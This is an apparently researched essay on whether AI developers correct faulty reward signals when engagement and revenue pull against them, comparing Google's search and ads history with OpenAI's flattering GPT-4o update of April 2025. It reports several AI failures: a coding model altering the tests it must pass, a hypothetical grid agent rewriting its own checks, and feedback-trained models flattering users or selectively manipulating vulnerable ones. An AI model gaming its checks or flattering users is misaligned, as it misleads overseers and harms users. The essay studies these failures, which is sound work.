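# Can AI developers keep correcting their reward signals when engagement and revenue pull the other way?

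## What does it mean to correct a proxy, and why might revenue get in the way?

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Exam grades are a proxy for learning, and AI developers use user ratings, test scores and return visits as proxies for whether a chatbot does people any good. Correcting a proxy means changing the measure, or the decision rule that depends on it, after finding that it rewards the wrong thing. AI developers do this routinely. Search companies have also repaired their ranking signals for decades while selling advertising beside the results, and some people take that record as a reason to expect AI developers to cope too. It is less clear that a company will keep correcting a measure when the faulty version brings in more users and money.

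Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it hard. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. For example, when officials judged British schools by the number of GCSE exams that pupils passed at grade C or above, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. Extra help for a pupil safely on course for a B, or nowhere near a C, would not have raised the count.

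### How a chatbot learns from scores

Developers introduce proxies when they train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model a prompt, score its responses, and adjust it so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines several, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights also matter, because adding a new signal without changing the others makes every older one count for less.

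People cannot score every response, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model learns to give each response a number, and the gap between the two numbers predicts the choice. Under the standard formula, a gap of 2 means the rater has about an 88 per cent chance of picking the higher-scoring response. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a proxy for the raters, and their quick preferences are a proxy for what users need. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how continued optimisation against a fixed reward model usually keeps raising its score, while quality as people judge it improves for a while and then often gets worse.

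Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as when a coding model alters the tests its program must pass instead of fixing the program. Sycophancy is when a model agrees with, praises or validates users more than the facts or their interests warrant. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trace sycophancy to the timing of the feedback. Raters choose the response they prefer at the end of a single exchange, when agreement is pleasant and the results of bad advice are still weeks away. OpenAI gave a compatible explanation for its flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, saying that an added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had probably contributed.

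Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, but it is harder to spot than an altered test because the flattered user gives a sincere thumbs-up. A developer deceived by an altered test will object on finding out.

### The argument from a fixed objective

AI safety researchers have long argued that hard optimisation of an imperfect proxy ends in disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The human gives a machine a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the machine increases that proxy as far as the world allows.

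Because the proxy does not protect the attributes it omits, each of them ends at its lowest possible value if the process settles. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then showed that the human's true utility eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result holds whichever J attributes the human picks and whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

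Their example is a content-recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limits on users' attention and screen space. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the optimiser moves resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5. A designer who checked at this point would be pleased. The total then drops to about 14 as diversity and well-being fall to zero, while the proxy keeps rising. The loss stops there only because attributes in this small example cannot go below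 zero; the theorem covers cases where the minimum is far lower.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe for a very capable agent. They considered an objective that scores outcomes and that the designer sets once. The information required is the amount needed to single out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks in case others prove unattainable. For a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, they estimated the number of fallbacks at perhaps millions or billions. If rewarded for reducing outages, such an agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then rewrite the simulator that checks its code.

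The proof relies on strong assumptions about how little the value of one outcome reveals about another, though the authors argue that relaxing them helps less than one might hope. They also concede that most known reward hacking is benign and that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but nobody can list all the failures in advance.

### The reply: people repair proxies

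Both disaster results apply when nobody changes the objective after the start. Real developers do change theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze this case in the second half of their paper, where the human checks in at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the machine off.

Checking in alone does not guarantee improvement. In the worst case, the machine wrecks an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the first check, so the only safe course is to switch it off at once. To guarantee improvement, the machine must be efficient, meaning it gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for gains on the proxy. It must also change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and leave them able to change the proxy. People can then include in each new proxy whatever matters most at that moment, and replace it before the gains turn into losses.

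*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeatedly correcting a reward model reduces over-optimisation. The researchers ran four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's responses, retraining the reward model and training the chatbot again. A larger model stood in for human raters, which let them compare the proxy score with a "true" one. The gap between the scores narrowed over the rounds, but gains levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained under every design they tried. Starting each round from the original model worked best. When they continued from the latest model instead, it failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. The experiments used small models and simulated raters, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial systems, but the difficulty of recovery is a reason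 to correct the reward model early.

Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, has made this sort of repair in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters in Meta's apps. The team's main reward signal came from trained annotators, but it also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 per cent. But engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9 per cent in a week-long A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard and set a ceiling of 65 per cent on that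 preference score. Engagement grew again in later versions.

The correction was quick and competent, but it was aimed at increasing engagement, which was the team's stated goal. Any version that raised engagement would have passed the same A/B test, even if it left users worse off.

### What a repair needs

The reply to the disaster argument depends on who corrects the proxy. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees how the world is changing, wants true utility to rise, controls the proxy and acts before the damage is done. If any one of these is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. For a company, they become four conditions for correction: detection (someone notices the fault), motive (the company gains by fixing it), authority (those who notice can act) and time (the harm can still be undone).

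Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. Detection fails at a call centre that scores its staff on how quickly calls end. Staff start cutting off difficult callers, who take their business elsewhere without complaining. The manager would want to know, but the figures look excellent. Motive fails at a garage that pays its mechanics for every part they fit. The owner learns that they are replacing sound parts and could end the scheme tomorrow, but makes more money by keeping it. A teacher who sees exam drill crowding out everything else has the motive to stop but not the authority, because the ministry sets the exam. A forestry company that pays crews by volume of timber may discover that they have felled the oldest trees. It can change the rule the same afternoon, but the trees will take two hundred years to grow back.

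Commercial pressure mainly affects the motive and authority to correct a proxy. A rich company is, if anything, better able than a poor one to detect faults because it can pay for testers, surveys and experiments, although it will probably measure most carefully what it sells. How fast a harm becomes permanent depends mainly on the technology and how people use it, though competition also matters because it shortens the time a company allows for testing. Motive depends directly on how the company earns its money. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and targets for retention (the share of users who come back after a given time) reward continued interaction even when less would serve the user better.

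A researcher who finds a fault in the proxy needs someone senior to delay a launch or give up some growth so it can be fixed. If the fault is losing the company customers, that person is easy to persuade. If it is bringing customers in, the researcher has to persuade people whose own targets will suffer, and formal power to object may count for little.

### Faults that cost money and faults that earn it

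Faults differ in how their repair affects revenue. If a coding model fakes its test results, the customer finds a broken program and may cancel, so the repair pays for itself. Other faults raise an engagement metric, a measure of use such as daily active users, session length or how often users return. Repairing such a fault can cost the company money even when every user would be better off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how people can use something more without benefiting more. For example, someone at a party eats nearly the whole bowl of potato chips, and the host, taking this for enjoyment, refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. In the model, each user has an impulsive side ("system 1") and a considered side ("system 2"), and the considered side's wishes count as the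 user's real ones. The user moves through a stream of items. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next one without deliberating. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stop.

Write v for the average value of an item while the considered side is still interested, W for the value of the time it takes, and q for the chance after each item that the interest continues. Then:

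- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average net benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each line is the overrun, the items that the user consumes after ceasing to want them. It lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Pull on impulse (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
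|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judged its changes by session length would approve every step from the first row to the fourth, and then its heaviest users would quit "cold turkey." Better content also lengthens sessions, so session length alone cannot show whether users benefited. Content can also hold people longer by taking more time to deliver what they came for, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough.

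Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, so their model will not exactly fit a chatbot that answers questions. Its most useful assumption for AI companies is that the platform wants only what is best for its users. The platform still goes wrong because it can't tell from users' behaviour whether they benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys as a remedy. A platform can ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed.

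Now suppose the platform has the survey results and earns money from each item viewed. It knows that its users would be best off in the first row of the table, and that moving them there from the fourth would cut viewing by two-thirds. Users who leave put some pressure on it, and a good rival adds to this by making time spent elsewhere worth more. But in the model, people leave only when the product, including the overrun, is worth less to them than the alternative. Until then, the company can withhold most of the benefit from them and see only growth in its usage figures.

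## What did search engines show about correcting a proxy that also earns money?

Search companies have faced both sorts of fault. Spam in the results annoys users and eventually threatens the company's income, so users and the company both want it gone. A page crowded with ads, or a design that makes people search three times to get one answer, can raise revenue, at least for a while. Google's handling of both faults is unusually well documented because the US government's antitrust case made public private emails between its executives.

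### How site owners gamed the links

A search engine cannot directly measure how useful a page is. Links between pages were the proxy that Brin and Page chose in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google. They treated a link as a recommendation, and gave it more weight when the page making it was itself well linked. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then A's score, called PageRank, is:

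PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

C(T) is the number of outgoing links on page T, so a page divides its influence among the pages it links to. The constant d is usually 0.85.

A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. Suppose a shop owner creates 1,000 such pages that each link only to the shop's page. Each passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and the shop's score rises from 0.15 to 127.65. Links were a decent sign of merit while people made them for reasons other than ranking. Once a high ranking was worth money, site owners bought links, swapped them and built "link farms" like this one.

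Search companies responded by changing the signals. Google's Penguin update of 2012, for instance, demoted sites that appeared to have manufactured their links. Before Google launches a change, hired raters score the results against written guidelines, and the company then runs an A/B test on a small share of users. The raters' scores help the search-quality team decide whether the change is an improvement. That team judges and improves unpaid results and is separate from the staff who sell advertising. The scores do not take revenue into account, and they do not set the rank of any page.

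Sites never stopped gaming search rankings, because a high ranking is valuable. Fortune (2024) put the search-optimisation industry, which helps sites rank higher, at $76 billion in 2023. Plenty of that work is legitimate. But a site can also use affiliate links, which earn it a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something, and the commission is the same whether the site's review is careful or worthless.

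### How well the repairs have worked

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked search results for product reviews for about a year. They wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 unpaid results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 until September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time. For comparison, the researchers also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies a simple word-matching formula to a collection of 200 million popular pages.

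| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results containing affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam sites, as a share of the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Mass-produced review sites, as a share of the most common sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

In a large sample of the same collection, only 2.35 per cent of pages had affiliate links. Pages near the top of the commercial engines' results had more of these links on average and more repetitive wording.

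Some of the gap in the first row is not a sign of poor ranking, because an honest review can carry an affiliate link and the commercial engines returned more reviews. Reviews made up 54 to 59 per cent of their results, compared with 39 per cent of ChatNoir's. The spam figures are stronger evidence of a problem. ChatNoir uses a crude formula that no spammer bothers to target, and it let in less spam than commercial engines backed by billions of dollars, which is roughly what Goodhart's law would predict.

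More encouragingly, Google's results ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than they started with. Several spam sites disappeared from its results after two updates in August and September 2022. Affiliate pages rose again between updates and fell after the next one. Bing's results improved more, from a worse starting point. The number of affiliate links on the pages that had the most of them fell by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, though Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had cracked down or had benefited from Google's updates. But the vocabulary of the pages grew more repetitive on every engine, which the researchers took as a sign that overall quality might not have improved.

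The researchers concluded that search engines and spammers were in a constant struggle, with neither winning for good. Product reviews are a hard case because every sale pays a commission, and the results do not show how search performs on other subjects. Even so, the companies kept making repairs that had measurable effects. Those effects wore off each time, so search companies have to keep paying people to make new repairs.

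A search company has a good reason to pay to correct its rankings, because someone who keeps landing on fake reviews may go straight to a shop's website next time. But poor results may also earn the company money, because someone who finds nothing useful in the unpaid results may click on an advertisement instead.

### The founders' warning and the firewall

Brin and Page saw this problem before they had a business. In an appendix on "mixed motives", they reported that one of the top results for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded engines to favour advertisers over the people searching.

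Brin and Page also argued that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. An engine funded by advertising could therefore have little motive to improve beyond a certain point, even if it treated every advertiser impartially. They concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine in the academic world.

Google became an advertising company instead and tried to manage the conflict by separating its search staff from its advertising staff. Search Engine Journal's *Emails Show Google Search & Ad Execs Working Together* quotes John Mueller, a Google employee who speaks to website owners, as saying in 2015 that there was a "very, very strong firewall" between paid and unpaid search. He was responding to a rumour that Google made unpaid results worse so that people would click on advertisements, which he called "definitely not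 true".

A firewall protects authority, one of the four conditions for correction, by stopping the people who sell advertisements from ordering a change to the rankings. It does less about motive, because the advertising and ranking teams both work for a company that gets most of its money from advertising.

### The code yellow of 2019

On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising business, and a colleague named Shiv declared a "code yellow", Google's name for an internal emergency. Dischler's email *Search revenue code yellow* (2019) lists three causes of weak search revenue. The number of searches was growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, possibly in part because of Google's browser, Chrome. Product changes meant to raise revenue were running slightly later than the year before. Demand was weak among some advertisers and in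 some sectors, including US financial services and cars.

The emergency would end once the numbers had matched the forecast for at least a week and the team believed it was on track to meet its revenue launch targets in full. Neither condition included a measure of search quality. The email asked Ben Gomes, who ran search, and Darin Fisher, who worked on Chrome, each to provide someone to investigate the shortfall in searches. It also asked recipients to keep the matter within a small group, partly because Google prided itself on "not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

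The code yellow lasted seven weeks, and Google moved engineers from search and Chrome to work on it, according to Bloomberg's report from the antitrust trial, *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (The Star).

Gomes and two senior colleagues, Fox and Shashi Thakur, had already spent several days arguing about growth targets in an email thread, *Re: Getting ridiculous*, which became public in 2023. Finance staff wanted the search team to raise its target for daily users by a few million. The company also had a separate goal of 2 per cent more commercial searches that year. Thakur replied that the team had no way to produce an exact number of users, and that some of its best work might reduce the number of searches.

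Thakur explained this by comparing search to a shopping mall. Each shop is a user's task, each product the user looks at is a search, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The search team wanted people to come back often but finish each visit quickly, which could mean looking at fewer products. Thakur expected this to bring in more searches and clicks eventually, so the disagreement was partly about how long the company was prepared to wait for the revenue.

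On 6 February, Gomes wrote that it was good to aspire to more searches and more users, and that his team could help investigate a loss of searches. But he was uneasy about helping to make up lost revenue. "We are getting too close to the money," he wrote, and he worried that growth was "all we are thinking about".

Counting searches has the same weakness as counting session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. People search more when they find search useful, but also when their first attempt fails. After the code yellow ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, complained to Gomes that the "query softness" was continuing. Gomes pointed out in a draft reply that Google could easily increase searches in the short term by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He never sent the reply, and he testified at the trial that Google would never have done those things.

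Gomes and Raghavan then met and agreed to stop using the number of searches as a metric. They replaced it with a count of groups of searches, so three attempts at the same task would presumably no longer count as three successes. The search team thus got a proxy corrected, with the advertising chief's agreement, during a revenue shortfall. About a year later, Gomes left the post, and Raghavan eventually headed both search and advertising. The trial report does not connect Gomes's departure to the dispute. But an executive who runs both sides has to settle conflicts between them without a colleague of equal rank defending the search results.

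A Google spokesperson replied publicly that unpaid results "are not affected by our ads systems" or by the advertisements shown for a search. Nothing in the emails contradicts this, because a company can keep advertising data out of its ranking formula and still let advertising targets determine what its search engineers work on. In his unsent draft, Gomes complained that most of search's new staff had gone to growth projects and said he feared too little was going into research.

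Later emails from 2019 are more awkward for Google. Search Engine Journal reports that Dischler told a Chrome executive that the search team was helping to speed up a "very revenue positive" mobile layout, and asked whether there were "other ranking tweaks we can push out quickly". Search Engine Journal took this as evidence that Google changed search rankings to benefit advertising. The surrounding messages suggest something narrower. The ranking changes the Chrome team discussed were in the browser's address bar, where it planned to move suggested searches nearer the top so that people would run more of them. That would still put a revenue target ahead of the user's convenience, but it would not change the order of results on the search page.

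One side's lawyers chose the exhibits to support their case, so the exhibits are not a random sample. The emails still show that the firewall did not keep revenue targets out of the search team's planning, and that senior people resisted those targets with some success.

### What the antitrust court found

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. The evidence included a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue if it made search significantly worse. Mehta reasoned that a company has monopoly power if it can lower quality without fear of losing users, just as it does if it can raise prices at will.

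The study shows that Google could have let search quality fall without losing users, but it doesn't show that Google did so, and Mehta described its search engine as the best in the industry. The result still matters for the comparison with AI, because if people would stay regardless, revenue can't be what keeps quality up. Correcting the proxy then depends on motives such as professional pride, the standing of the search-quality team or fear of a future rival. These may be strong, but new management could abandon them more easily than a financial motive.

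Advertisers fared worse, even though they were the ones paying. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote Mehta's findings that Google charged more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow, and that it made the product worse. Google told advertisers less about which searches had triggered their advertisements, and it stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an advertisement for searches related to the words the advertiser chose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* also quotes a 2016 remark by Dischler that Google had "never really had market pressure to clean up advertising". The slide gives no context for the remark, but the remark fits the court's findings.

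In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome, but barred it from exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, according to the blog Cases of Note (2025). Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to overturn the part of the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), published in October. They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A reversal would change Google's legal position, but the emails and the 2020 study would still be evidence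 of how the company worked.

### When Google cut its own advertising

The strongest evidence that a company can correct a profitable proxy comes from Google's advertising staff. An ordinary A/B test tends to favour more advertisements, since each extra one is another chance of a click. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) set out to measure how advertisements change people's later behaviour, which such tests miss. People who see poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements ("ads blindness"), while those who see good ones become more willing to look ("ads sightedness").

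Running the test for longer is not enough, because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements is much larger than the slow change in habits, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the product. The researchers therefore added a second stage. For about three months, one group saw the new version and another saw the old one, and then both groups saw identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned during the first stage.

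This gives an answer only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers showed the new version to a further group that they redrew every day from a large pool of users who normally saw the old one. On any given day, the long-exposed group and the fresh group were looking at the same version, so a difference in their clicking again measured learning. The habits changed along a curve close to

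learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where L is the final change and T sets how slowly people learn.

Suppose, for example, that extra advertisements immediately raise revenue by 4 per cent, that users eventually become 6 per cent less likely to click, and that T is 60 days. After two weeks, only about a fifth of that decline has happened and revenue is still up by 2.7 per cent, so a manager would launch the change. But revenue eventually settles at 1.04 × 0.94 of its original level, a loss of about 2.2 per cent.

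Google acted on the real results. In 2011, it changed the auction that decides which ads appear to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind their article, describes the model they then built to predict the long-run effect from short-run measures of an ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. The model let managers consider long-run effects without waiting three months for every decision.

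So some faults that look profitable during a test are not profitable over a longer period. Google could fix this one without sacrificing revenue, once it measured revenue properly. But because the fix relied on measuring revenue, the method detects harm to users only when the harm changes how often they click.

It isn't clear that the lesson stuck. In the 2019 thread, Nick Fox remarked that the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries". His remark doesn't establish how many ads the average person saw. But long-run measurement is easiest to ignore in a situation like the code yellow, because the experiments took about three months, roughly a financial quarter, and Dischler needed the revenue before the quarter ended. He wrote that year that missing the plan would mean missing investors' expectations "again", and that his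 team was "shaking the cushions" for launches.

### Claims to test on AI companies

Search is one industry, and most of the internal evidence comes from one company. It does support four predictions specific enough to be wrong about AI developers:

- Developers will keep repairing faults that drive users away, much as search engines keep removing spam, though they may have to repeat the repair as people or models find new ways around it. A fault that visibly costs a developer customers, and that it could fix but leaves alone for years, would count against this.
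- Repairs that reduce use or revenue will be slower, smaller or easier to reverse. The best counter-evidence would be a company that knowingly gives up growth to make such a repair and sticks to it through a bad quarter.
- Companies that measure effects over months will make better decisions for users than those that rely on tests lasting days. This should help only with harms that eventually change something the company tracks, such as cancellations.
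- Profitable faults will last longer where users have few good alternatives. A developer with strong rivals should be quicker to fix them, provided that users can recognise the better product and prefer it, which is far from certain when the fault is flattery.

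## How did a flattering ChatGPT update pass its tests in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth".

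OpenAI first published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short apology, and then, on 2 May, a longer post describing the tests and the decision to launch. That November, The New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation matches OpenAI's account on most points but adds details that the company left out.

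### What went into the update

OpenAI builds each update from many small adjustments. Engineers test these separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. The April adjustments included fresher data and better use of both user feedback and memory (ChatGPT's record of a user's earlier conversations). Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped make the combined model sycophantic.

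The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly presses it, and quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who asks about their own business plan would like to hear that it is good, while a paid rater has no stake in it.

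OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not say what that signal measured. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the simpler explanation that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would have directly tested whether that signal was responsible.

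OpenAI was less sure that memory contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found one in other models. It gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The study did not cover the April update, but it makes memory a more plausible contributor than OpenAI's wording suggests.

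### How a change of weight can favour flattery

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, so the total reward is:

reward = primary score + w × approval score

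| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | honesty |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | honesty |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | neither |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | flattery |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | flattery |

The order flips at 0.5, although the answers, their separate scores and the weight on the primary signal stay the same throughout.

The example also shows how adjustments that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. If three changes each have the effect of adding 0.2 to an approval weight that starts at zero, engineers who test them one at a time will see honesty win every time. Together, the changes raise the weight to 0.6, and flattery wins.

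Real training is less abrupt, because a model produces a range of answers and their probabilities shift gradually. Even a weak user preference for flattery can make the model more flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model already gives.

Meta published an experiment with such weights in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a heart, known as a Love reaction. They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent better odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up.

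They then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Visible reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | no |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | no |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | yes |

The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. As the weight on hearts rose, the model's replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye when nothing in the conversation called for it, because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. "Bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its replies, compared with 0.7 per cent at baseline.

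A manager who judged that version by hearts alone would have released it. The researchers found the needless goodbyes by reading conversations and concluded that such "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they could optimize for the signal.

### What the four checks showed

OpenAI put the April update through four kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
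|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High scores, but no test for sycophancy |
| Spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
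| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a launch test. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

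OpenAI knew it had trouble measuring personality. In August 2024, it released an earlier version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not describe exactly how the answers had changed. It called measuring such changes "an ongoing area of research".

The A/B test could not make up for the missing evaluation. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then tested it partly by counting them. If approval is a poor guide to a good answer, the same error affects both steps, and the test will tend to confirm whatever the training produced. Meta's results show how closely a training signal and a live test can agree. Across ten models, the average score from Han and colleagues' heart predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. That correlation supports using the predictor to forecast hearts,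 but it doesn't show whether developers should train models to earn them.

A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April model, whose flattery was blatant, but such a test could miss subtler faults. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who would reward encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

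Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration in these models. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in a real product. But it does show that a good average score on a sycophancy test is weak evidence of how a model treats a vulnerable minority of users.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

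Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI picked the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight and released HH.

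OpenAI gives a similar account but doesn't name the version or the team. The update had good evaluation and A/B test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

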